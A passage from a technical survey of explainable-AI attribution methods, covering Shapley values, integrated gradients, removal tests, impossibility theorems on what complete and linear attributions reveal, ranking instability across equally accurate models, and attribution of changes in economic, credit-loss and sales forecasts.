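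Interactions cause much of this conflict. With an additive value function, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always sum to the same total, so they rank every choice of R identically. The exact scores are then best by all three measures. Infidelity can still rank two flawed attributions differently from the other measures, which depend only on the order of the scores and not on their size.

Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight measures and argue that the disagreements among them are not measurement errors. Faithfulness requires an explanation to describe the model accurately, but a list of scores can be read as several different descriptions. A reader can take the scores as predictions of drops in the model's output, as a ranking, or as a selection of the inputs that matter. An evaluator therefore has to decide which changes to test, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how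 to combine the results.

Their case study is credit decisions in the United States, where lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, using an approved applicant as the baseline.

Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the top two factors would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the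 notice.

Ranking factors by single removals would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of these notices supports a baseline close to the approval threshold but does not settle how to divide interaction effects among factors.

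### Removal and unfamiliar inputs

Like the background average, removal tests can be criticized for creating inputs unlike the training data. The output may drop because of a black patch itself, not because the pixels under it are lost. Patch size also affects the results. When *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* covered parts of an image with grey squares, the attributions concentrated on the main object only if the squares were large.

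ROAR addresses this problem by training a new network on the altered data, so the network has seen such removals before it is tested. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests for that reason. However, retraining takes a lot of computation, and ROAR measures a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the data contain every measurement twice and the original network uses only the first copy. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first copy. When evaluators remove that copy, the new network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test.

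Filling the gaps with values drawn from real data, as the background average does, only partly solves the problem, and the sampling adds noise. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that this noise can make the attributions for two similar inputs differ, and derives a probabilistic bound on the noise.

Developers can instead train a network to handle missing inputs from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, a language model they trained to reconstruct text in which a random share of the words, from none to all, is replaced by a mask symbol. A user removes a word from the input by replacing it with the same symbol, and Madsen and colleagues say the training distribution includes such inputs by design.

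Interactions remain even with familiar masks, so the limit on single scores still applies. These masks also bring the value function closer to conditioning, because the network infers hidden words from the visible ones.

### Randomisation tests

An older kind of test checks only whether attributions depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random values and, in a separate test, trained networks on shuffled labels. Attributions should change substantially in both tests. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, guided backpropagation failed both, while gradient saliency and integrated gradients passed both.

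The evidence was disputed at the time. Another 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues claimed that explanations from trained and random networks were similar, both visually and by rank correlation. Two developers of integrated gradients replied in *A Note about* (2018) that this result came from choices made in the two comparisons. Their reply covered only integrated gradients, and they said they were not showing that explanation methods are trustworthy.

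Ignoring the signs of attribution scores can reverse the result of comparing two networks. In a small example, three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 1. One network's derivatives with respect to these pixels are 2, 3 and −1, and another's are 1, −2 and 1.5. Gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0.3 and −1 for the first network and 0, −0.2 and 1.5 for the second. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −1 when the signs are kept. It is 1 when they are ignored, because both networks' scores contain the same pixel values as a factor.

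Passing these tests is necessary but proves little about accuracy. A rule that returned the network's parameters in a scrambled order would pass the first one.

### Interventions inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with interventions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

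Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times distance give the same scores on this probe, as they do on any linear model. They averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews. They also trained a small neural network as a second probe, for which the three methods can give different scores.

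They increased one feature at a time and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects over 116 features. The importance column compares absolute sizes, and the direction column takes signs into account.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times distance | 0.256 | −0.054 |
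| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Four of these correlations (0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for them is fragile, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction.

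The attributions are exact for the linear probe, so the low directional correlations do not show that they misdescribe it. The interventions measured GPT-2's response, not the probe's. Averaging the scores also removes most of the information about direction. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is largely sampling error and its sign is close to arbitrary. The probe's weights avoid this problem and are the natural prediction for the effect of adding to a feature's activation.

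Scores for individual sentences matched the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features active in each of 100 sentences and compared the effects with the linear probe's scores. The directional correlation was 0.144 for the sentence's own scores and −0.311 for the averaged scores. For importance, the correlations were 0.202 for the sentence's own scores and 0.285 for the averaged scores, a difference that was not statistically significant.

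The experiment also shows that agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. On the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effects.

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had caused the change in sentiment. They either added a short clause with a sentiment word or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then measured how well high scores picked out the features whose activation had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP reached 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out.

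## What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal about a model

As the previous section showed, complete and linear scores correctly predict the effect of every removal in an additive model, but they may give no information about smaller changes. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, but the score for income gives only the effect of setting it to its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing when the model could be any member of a rich class.

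### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value and the other features stay fixed. The user considers two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with j" and "the output falls with j". A test is any rule that turns the attribution vector into a probability r of choosing the second behaviour.

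Specificity and sensitivity measure the quality of a test. Specificity is the probability that the test chooses the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the probability that the test chooses the second behaviour when the model has that one. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class that have the behaviour in question.

A user who ignores the attribution and chooses the second behaviour with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which sum to 1. The theorem is that every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

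specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem assumes that feature j can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its current value and that the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood. If the baseline is a distribution, only part of it has to lie outside. The theorem also assumes that the model class includes every function that behaves in the specified way near the input and continues piecewise linearly elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

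The theorem assumes linearity in its weaker sense, which constrains only the scores for additive models. It therefore covers integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline or a background average. It also covers Guided IG, which violates full linearity but gives each input of an additive model the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Bilodeau and colleagues leave Shapley values with conditioning to future work, although they expect a similar result.

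### The proof in one dimension

With a single input, completeness alone fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), so all complete methods agree. Let x = 1, let the baseline be 0, and join the following points with straight lines:

- p passes through (0, 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (1, 1).
- q passes through (0, 0), (0.9, 1.5) and (1, 1).

The functions p and q each continue beyond 1 with the slope they have just before it. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so both receive a score of 1, but the slope at the input is +5 for p and −5 for q.

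A test that uses only the score must conclude "falling" with the same probability r for both functions. It therefore correctly identifies p as rising with probability 1 − r and q as falling with probability r. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case probabilities, so they are at most 1 − r and r respectively, and their sum is at most 1.

The score need not be 1, because the segment between the baseline and 0.9 can start at any height without affecting the function near the input. If p starts at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), its score falls to 0, but its slope at the input remains 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, any behaviour near the input can occur with any score.

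Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. Suppose two models use only feature j, one computing p(xⱼ) and the other q(xⱼ). Both are additive, so feature j receives the same score of 1 as it would if it were the only input. The functions of the other features are zero, so completeness gives those features scores of zero. Both models therefore have the same attribution vector, with a 1 for feature j and 0 everywhere else.

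These counterexamples contain no interactions, so the difficulty differs from the one in the previous section. The score of 1 correctly describes what happens when feature j moves from 0 to 1, but we can't infer from it what happens between 0.9 and 1.1.

### Why gradients and linear models escape

Gradient saliency distinguishes p from q because its scores are the slopes, +5 and −5. The theorem does not cover gradient saliency because the method does not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for sufficiently small changes, a gradient-based test can detect with perfect specificity and sensitivity whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

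Their proposition needs one more condition, because it uses the same neighbourhood size for every model in the class. A function that is flat within 0.001 of the input and steep beyond that has the same gradient at the input as a constant function. Limiting how fast the slope can change, with the same limit for every model, rules out such cases. Even with this limit, complete attributions do not determine the slope at the input. The functions a² and 2a − a² both curve gently and both rise from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, but their slopes at a = 1 are 2 and 0.

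Gradients also become unreliable farther from the input. Extending the slope of p from the input back to 0.5 gives an output of −1.5, but the actual output is about 0.28.

The theorem does not apply to a linear forecaster because such a model violates the second assumption. Its slope near the input determines the whole function up to a constant, so the function cannot vary elsewhere in a way that changes the score but not the local slope. Dividing an observation's score by its difference from the baseline therefore gives its weight, unless that difference is zero.

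Additive models in general do not escape, since p and q are themselves additive.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attribution. The first is recourse, or finding out what a person could change to get a better decision. They define the task as deciding whether the average output is higher just above the feature's current value or just below it. The functions p and q show that a score of 1 is not enough to decide this.

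The second use is to detect spurious features that a model should ignore, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. The user wants to know whether small changes to the watermark's pixels affect the output. If a function rises from 0 to 1 before its input reaches 0.9 and then stays flat, small changes at the input have no effect, yet the score is 1. The version of p that starts at (0, 1) scores 0, even though small changes have a large effect.

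Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven showed in 2022 that attribution methods whose scores vary continuously can fail at recourse near a decision boundary, where the right advice changes. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input that meets the two assumptions. It also goes beyond the conflict between completeness and weak dependence, because it implies that complete and linear scores cannot even approximately depend on a network's local weights alone.

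### Polynomials with a random coefficient

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign of a score is wrong in a small family of polynomials:

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

The power n is fixed at 2 or more, the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is x = 1. The slope at the input is na − 1. If the baseline values X have a mean of zero, the score is a·(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1.

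If E[Xⁿ] lies between ½ and 1, the slope is positive and the score negative for any a between ½ and 2. When a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it falls in this range with probability 0.286, so the score has the wrong sign at least that often, though always less than half the time. For example, suppose the function is x² − x and the baseline distribution has a mean of zero and E[X²] = 0.6. The output is 0 at x = 1 and averages 0.6 over the baseline, so the score is −0.6, but the slope at x = 1 is +1.

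The proof uses the mean of zero, but the proposition does not state this condition, and the result can fail without it. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The baseline is closer to the input, so the average slope between them better indicates the slope at the input.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Training might seldom produce functions like p and q. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age) and convolutional networks on three image datasets (handwritten digits from MNIST, clothing from Fashion-MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10). Average test accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

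They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and explained each network's outputs on 20 test examples. To establish the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time over 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. For images, they varied only a sample of ten pixels.

If a feature's score exceeded a threshold, the recourse test predicted that raising the feature would raise the output. The test for spurious features used the absolute value of the score. A feature counted as influential if the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample. Repeating each test with 40 thresholds gave a curve of true positives against false positives, where random guessing falls on the diagonal.

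SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three methods that are more local did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but no better on others: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). On images, all the methods were close to random. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the tabular networks had learned simpler functions, for which a gradient is a better guide. They published their results as curves without summary figures, so the size of each difference is hard to state.

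Part of the recourse result comes from the test itself. In a linear model, a feature below its baseline gets a score with the opposite sign to its weight. One of the two baselines for integrated gradients was each tabular feature's mean, which was zero. If a feature's values lie symmetrically around the baseline, comparing raw scores with a threshold does no better than chance, even when the model is linear. The other baseline was each feature's minimum, so no value fell below it. This may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline.

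The threshold test resembles how people use these scores in practice, so its failure still matters to them. The same objection does not apply to the theorem, which holds even when the user knows the input and the baseline and can choose any test.

### How much the theorem rules out

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case values over a class that includes every piecewise linear function, and trained networks are not an even sample of that class. A test that works on 99% of trained networks and fails on the rest could still have a specificity and sensitivity that sum to less than 1. The theorem therefore shows that completeness and linearity provide no guarantee, but not that every use of SHAP amounts to guessing. The eight datasets are limited evidence of how often the scores mislead in practice.

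Knowing a limit on a model's slope helps only when the score is near the maximum that limit allows. For example, if no slope exceeds 1, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 means the function must be a straight line with slope 1. If slopes can reach 5, both p and q remain possible.

A second reply is that attributions compare the input with a baseline rather than measure the effect of small changes, and for p and q this comparison is correct. A user who cares about small changes can choose a baseline near the input. With a baseline of 0.95, the feature's score is 0.25 for p and −0.25 for q, so the scores have the same signs as the slopes. The theorem doesn't apply here because the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. But for a single feature, this score is only the difference between two outputs of the model, which the user could have computed without an attribution method.

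Completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy them. The theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of such methods. Some readers have instead taken it to mean that the axioms contradict each other. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist".

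### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on nearby inputs. They analyse the cost of this approach for spurious features. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range of width δ. The user evaluates the model at n random points and reports an effect if the output moves at any of them. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

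1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The formula follows from the limit on steepness. If the effect reaches ε at some point, it stays above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side, so a random point lands where the effect is visible with probability 2ε/(Lδ). When several features can change together, the probability is this fraction raised to the power of the number of features.

Their example is a ten-pixel watermark, with L = 1, changes of up to 5% in each pixel and an effect of 1%. The fraction is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and they conclude that roughly 20,000 evaluations give over 90% sensitivity.

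This figure is too optimistic for effects at the edge of the range. If the effect peaks when all ten pixels are at their maximum, only half of the visible stretch for each pixel lies within the range, so the fraction falls to 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million. A sample of 20,000 random points would almost certainly miss the effect. A regular grid with three equally spaced values per pixel detects every such effect with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations, because every input is within 0.0083 of a grid point in each pixel, less than the 0.01 over which the effect must remain visible.

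Three evaluations are enough to test a single pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with the number of features if a test has to work on every function with the given limit on steepness. Linear models need far fewer evaluations, since n + 1 suitably chosen ones completely determine a linear function of n inputs.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

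Even when an attribution describes its model correctly, retraining can produce an equally accurate model with different attributions. Laberge and colleagues show this with artificial data from a function in which x₁ and x₂ have symmetric roles and a correlation of 0.75. They trained five neural networks, whose typical test errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, well below the target's standard deviation of 4.91.

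They then explained one input at which all four features had the same value. Four of the networks gave x₂ a larger Shapley value than x₁, and the fifth gave x₁ the larger value. The fifth network had the second-lowest error, so accuracy was no reason to discard it. The average Shapley values across all five were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, although the true function treats the two features alike. By linearity, averaging the networks' outputs first would give the same values.

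Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only the comparisons on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. In the example, x₁ and x₂ rank above x₃, which ranks above x₄, but x₁ and x₂ are not ranked against each other. The method works for linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not yet for neural networks.

Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, turned this disagreement into an impossibility theorem in a preprint of May 2026. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average absolute Shapley value across a dataset. They ask for three properties:

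- Faithful: if a model gives j more importance than k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores that sum to a change in output.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to j and another gives more to k. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for the model that gives more importance to k, but faithfulness to that model requires k to be above j. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

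The proof shows only that a single ranking cannot match two rankings that disagree, and it doesn't rely on anything specific to correlation, neural networks or Shapley values. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often good models rank inputs differently. Suppose inputs a and b are equally useful for forecasting, each with a variance of 1, and the best linear forecaster is 0.45a + 0.45b. By symmetry, the forecasters 0.6a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.6b are equally accurate, but they rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

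Correlation between a and b makes such pairs hard to reject. Each unequal forecaster's mean squared error is 0.045·(1 − ρ) higher than the best forecaster's, where ρ is that correlation. The difference is 0.045 when the inputs are uncorrelated but only 0.0009 at a correlation of 0.98.

Conditioning brings the scores closer together, but their order still reverses between f = x₁ and f = x₂. At a correlation of 0.8, the earlier example f = x₁ received conditional scores of 0.6 and 0.4, while f = x₂ receives 0.4 and 0.6.

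### What the Lean proof establishes

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step. The core theorem assumes the Rashomon property and needs no other axioms. The full project contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms. Six of the axioms describe how trained models behave. They include exact formulas for how often boosted decision trees, which are added to a model one after another, use each correlated feature.

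These idealised formulas imply that at a correlation of 0.9, the dominant feature in a group is 5.26 times as important as the others. In experiments with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. The Lean proofs show that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms fit real models. Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary random training always has the Rashomon property when features are correlated, but this relies on a proposition whose proof they call informal.

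Their experiments on a standard breast cancer dataset, which has 30 features and so 435 feature pairs, give more direct evidence. The table shows how many pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between runs.

| What varied between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| XGBoost models, with different data splits | 162 |
| XGBoost models, with the data fixed | 102 |
| Neural networks | 380 |
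| KernelSHAP samples, with one network fixed | 47 |

The last row shows that sampling error in the Shapley values explains only a small part of the instability among neural networks. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons for XGBoost and 40% for neural networks. Highly correlated features with clearly different importance mostly kept their order.

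### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, a procedure that trains many models and averages their importance scores. Averaging makes the ranking more stable, but equally useful features end up tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. The averaged ranking also describes what this kind of training tends to produce, which can differ from the ranking of the one model in use.

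Features in a group tie exactly only if each dominates in the same number of models, which rarely happens in a random set of models. So in practice someone has to decide when two averages are close enough to count as tied. Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test based on how much the difference varies between models.

Averaging can also require many models. The order of the two tumour measurements still changed 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but this is weak evidence of stability because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, and two ensembles that both contain all 50 must give the same order. Their formula gives about 120 models for an error rate of 5%.

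They conclude that a fairness audit based on one model's SHAP ranking is a coin flip when a proxy for a protected characteristic is correlated with an equally important feature. This holds for an audit of the training procedure, because the result would depend on the random seed. But an auditor who wants to know about one deployed model does not need other models to give the same ranking.

### Correlated inputs in a linear forecaster

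Linear forecasters have the same problem when someone refits them. In a regression with two standardised inputs, the variance of the difference between the two estimated weights is

2σ²/(m·(1 − ρ)),

where σ² is the noise variance and m is the number of observations. Caraker and colleagues derive this expression as a lower bound for unbiased estimates, and ordinary least squares attains it in large samples.

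Suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.3, the noise variance is 1 and there are 100 observations. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the estimated difference between the weights has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the estimated weights are in the wrong order about 2% of the time. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation is 1.0 and the order is wrong about 38% of the time.

Least squares gives the same weights on the same data, regardless of the random seed. The weights change when new data arrive or a statistical office revises old figures. Refitting a state-space model can change its observation weights in the same way. Each fitted model still has an exact decomposition, but successive decompositions can divide almost the same forecast very differently between correlated series.

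The combined contribution of correlated series is more stable than their individual contributions. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, the sum of the two estimated weights has a standard deviation of only 0.1. When both inputs differ from their baselines by the same amount, their combined contribution depends only on this sum, so a forecaster can report it with much more confidence than the split between them.

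## Explaining forecasts when a neural network replaces the linear model

In a linear state-space model, the news decomposition divides a forecast revision exactly among the new data releases. A neural network has no such formula, so its users have to run it on altered data and divide up the resulting changes in the forecast. The results depend on which data they alter and in what order.

### Withholding one release at a time

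*Performance of LSTM Neural Networks in Nowcasting during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Hopp, 2021) compares LSTM networks with a dynamic factor model, a state-space model common in nowcasting. Both models estimated quarterly growth in world merchandise exports, by value and by volume, and in services exports, using 45 economic indicators in total. Hopp trained them on data up to the end of 2019 and tested them on the figures available at each date during the pandemic. The averaged predictions of ten LSTMs had a lower mean absolute error than the dynamic factor model's in 10 of the 15 combinations of series and quarter.

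To explain why a forecast changed between two weeks, Hopp's software withholds the new figures for one variable, leaving the network with the data it had the week before, and records how the forecast changes. It repeats this for every variable with new data and separately measures the effect of revisions to older figures. It then multiplies all the effects by a single factor so that they sum to the actual change in the forecast.

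Rescaling the scores makes them complete, but it hides the interaction in the nonlinear forecaster N = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1·a²·b. Let the old data be (0, 0) and the new data (2, 1), so the forecast rises by 1.9. Withholding a and b in turn gives effects of 1.6 and 0.7, which sum to 2.3 because they count the interaction twice. Multiplying them by 1.9/2.3, or about 0.83, gives scores of 1.32 and 0.58, which sum to 1.9.

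Rescaling also violates the linearity axiom. The linear terms of N alone give scores of 1.2 and 0.3, and the interaction term alone gives 0.2 to each input. Those scores sum to 1.4 and 0.5, but the rescaled scores for N as a whole are 1.32 and 0.58.

For a linear model, the factor is exactly 1. Hopp reports that it was almost always close to 1 in tests of the LSTM, but gives no figures. A factor of 1 does not rule out interactions, because they can cancel. In the model a + b + c + ab − ac, if all three inputs change from 0 to 1, the withheld effects are 1, 2 and 0. These sum to the full change of 3, so no rescaling is needed. But a and c still interact, since changing c from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the forecast when a is 0 and nothing when a is 1.

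A factor far from 1 can make the scores misleading. In the model a + b − 1.5ab, changing both inputs from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5, but withholding either one raises it to 1. Both effects are −0.5 and the factor is −0.5, so both rescaled scores are +0.25. A user who sees only the rescaled scores would not know that each release lowered the forecast, given the other.

The LSTM scores also use a different reference point from news. Hopp fills gaps in recent data with each series' mean, so the scores usually compare a new figure with that mean instead of with the model's forecast of the figure. Suppose industrial production grows by 0% on average, the model had already forecast 3% from other data, and the published figure is 3%. The news is zero, but the network's forecast can still change when 3% replaces the mean. The software can instead fill gaps with a forecast from the series' own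 past, which brings the comparison closer to news. Hopp describes the whole method as experimental.

### Walks between two forecast runs

Banks have to explain changes in their forecasts even when much more than the data has changed. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) consider two US exercises. CCAR is the Federal Reserve's review of whether large banks have enough capital to survive a severe recession. CECL is an accounting standard that requires lenders to set aside money for expected credit losses. Between two runs, a bank may change its loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the managers' adjustments. Mei and Lin work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

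Practitioners often explain the difference between two forecasts by replacing the old inputs with the new ones in sequence and rerunning the forecast after each replacement. The changes in the forecast always sum to the total difference, but the size of each change can depend on the order of replacement.

The two possible walks for N are the two orders that its Shapley value averages over. The table compares the scores from these walks with those from the other procedures.

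| Procedure | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding each input | 1.60 | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| Withholding and rescaling | 1.32 | 0.58 | 1.90 |
| Walk, a first | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Walk, b first | 1.60 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| Shapley value | 1.40 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.43 | 1.90 |

Withholding gives each input the credit it would receive if it came last, whereas a walk gives the credit for an interaction only to the later input. If a bank always replaces its models last, the models' contribution will include every interaction with the new loans and the new scenario. Keeping the same order every year makes reports consistent, but the order still determines which input gets the credit.

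### Owen values and the cost of each method

Averaging over all orders removes the dependence on order but requires many more model runs. If the old and new forecasts are already available, a walk through k inputs takes k − 1 further runs, while exact Shapley values take 2ᵏ − 2. With five broad inputs, the walk takes 4 runs and the Shapley values take 30, which may be practical. With fifteen inputs, the counts rise to 14 and 32,766.

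The Owen value reduces the number of runs by grouping the inputs. It averages only over walks that finish one group before starting the next, covering every order of the groups and every order within each group. The table applies Mei and Lin's formulas to fifteen inputs in five groups of three.

| Method | Additional runs |
|---|---|
| One walk | 14 |
| Exact Shapley value | 32,766 |
| Owen value | 510 |
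| Shapley value estimated from 100 random walks | up to 1,400 |
| KernelSHAP | one per sampled subset |
| Integrated gradients with 100 steps | 100 gradient calculations |

If each run takes an hour, computing the exact Shapley values takes 3.7 years and computing the Owen values takes about three weeks. Running the forecasts in parallel shortens the wait but not the total computing time.

The Owen value is a different rule from the Shapley value, not a faster way to calculate it. Suppose an extra loss of $120 million arises only when unemployment, house prices and the loan portfolio all change. The Shapley value attributes $40 million to each. If unemployment and house prices form one group, the portfolio changes last in half of the permitted walks, so the Owen value attributes $60 million to the portfolio and $30 million to each economic variable. Inputs with the same role can therefore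 receive different scores when they are in different groups, which violates symmetry.

In exchange, the Owen value keeps each group's total the same however finely the bank divides the group. With the Shapley value, the economic scenario receives $60 million if the bank treats it as one input and $80 million if unemployment and house prices are separate inputs. The Owen value gives the scenario $60 million in both cases. Since the choice of groups affects the result, Mei and Lin recommend choosing them before looking at the attributions.

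Sampling random walks estimates the Shapley value itself, and Mei and Lin recommend reporting the sampling error. Running each sampled order in reverse as well reduces this error. If every interaction involves only two inputs, a single order and its reverse give exact scores, because each input in a pair comes second once. With fifteen inputs, this takes at most 28 runs.

All these methods except integrated gradients need forecasts from mixtures of old and new inputs, and some mixtures are impossible. A new model may require data fields that the old loan file lacks, or managers may have approved an adjustment for only one scenario. When inputs can't be changed separately, Mei and Lin suggest combining them into one.

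Integrated gradients avoids these mixtures, but it needs a meaningful straight line between the two runs, and there is none between two versions of a program. It also fails when a model sorts a continuous input into bands. Suppose a model assigns a loss rate of 2% when unemployment is below 6% and 5% otherwise. If unemployment rises from 5% to 7%, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the computed score is zero, whereas a walk would record the full increase of three percentage points in the loss rate.

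Mei and Lin compare the methods' formulas and practical limits but report no results from actual bank forecasts, so they don't show how much the choice of order matters in practice.

### Promotions in a sales forecast

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) applies a walk to a neural network that forecasts grocery sales. The network is based on WaveNet, a convolutional design for generating audio. It forecasts the next 16 days of sales for 174,685 combinations of store and product from the retailer Corporación Favorita, using the past 90 days of sales and promotions.

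The walk starts with every input at a baseline value and replaces these with the true values one group at a time, for example the seasonal pattern, then the recent trend, then promotions. Kechyn uses one fixed order and acknowledges that another order or baseline would change the contributions. Because promotions come last in this example, they would receive all of any interaction effect with past sales.

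The contributions also depend on the scale of the output. Kechyn trains the network to predict log(1 + sales). Suppose the baseline value of 1 + sales is 10, and the trend and a promotion each double it. On the log scale, each contributes 0.69 in either order. In units sold, whichever is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes 20.

Kechyn chose the walk after trying to sum gradient-based SHAP scores within each group. For a product that was almost always on promotion, the summed scores for promotions could be near zero. Kechyn thinks this falsely suggests that the model ignores promotions, and prefers to measure how much the forecast changes when the promotion data are withheld.

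A score near zero can still be correct. A promotion scores zero against a background in which the product is always on promotion, however much the model relies on promotions, just as a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline. Scores within a group can also cancel because the effects cancel. In an additive model, exact Shapley values summed over a group equal the group's contribution in a walk from the same baseline, so any difference between the two must come from the baseline, interactions or estimation error.

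To test faithfulness, Kechyn masked input positions in order of their scores and measured how much faster the forecast changed than with random masking. The gap between the two curves averaged 0.217 across 30 series. Revealing the highest-scoring positions first also recovered the forecast faster than revealing positions in random order, with an average gap of 0.271. Both gaps were statistically significant and remained so with five background samples, but they varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44.

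The test ranked single positions and depended on a SHAP background sample, so it appears to have assessed the SHAP scores rather than the group contributions from the walk. It also used random order as the baseline, which is easy to beat. Masking the most recent days first would have been a harder comparison.

Kechyn also used SHAP scores to measure reliance on promotions in 40 series with promotions on 15% to 85% of days. The ratio of the average absolute score on promotion days to the average on other days had a median of 1.02 and a mean of 2.70. It was above 2 for about a fifth of the series. Kechyn concludes that promotions matter little to the forecasts for most series.

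A ratio near 1 is weak evidence for this conclusion. If a linear model gives each day's promotion indicator a weight of w, and half of the days in the background have promotions, the indicator scores 0.5w on promotion days and −0.5w on other days. The ratio of absolute scores is then 1 however large w is.

### A VAR and a neural network on the same trades

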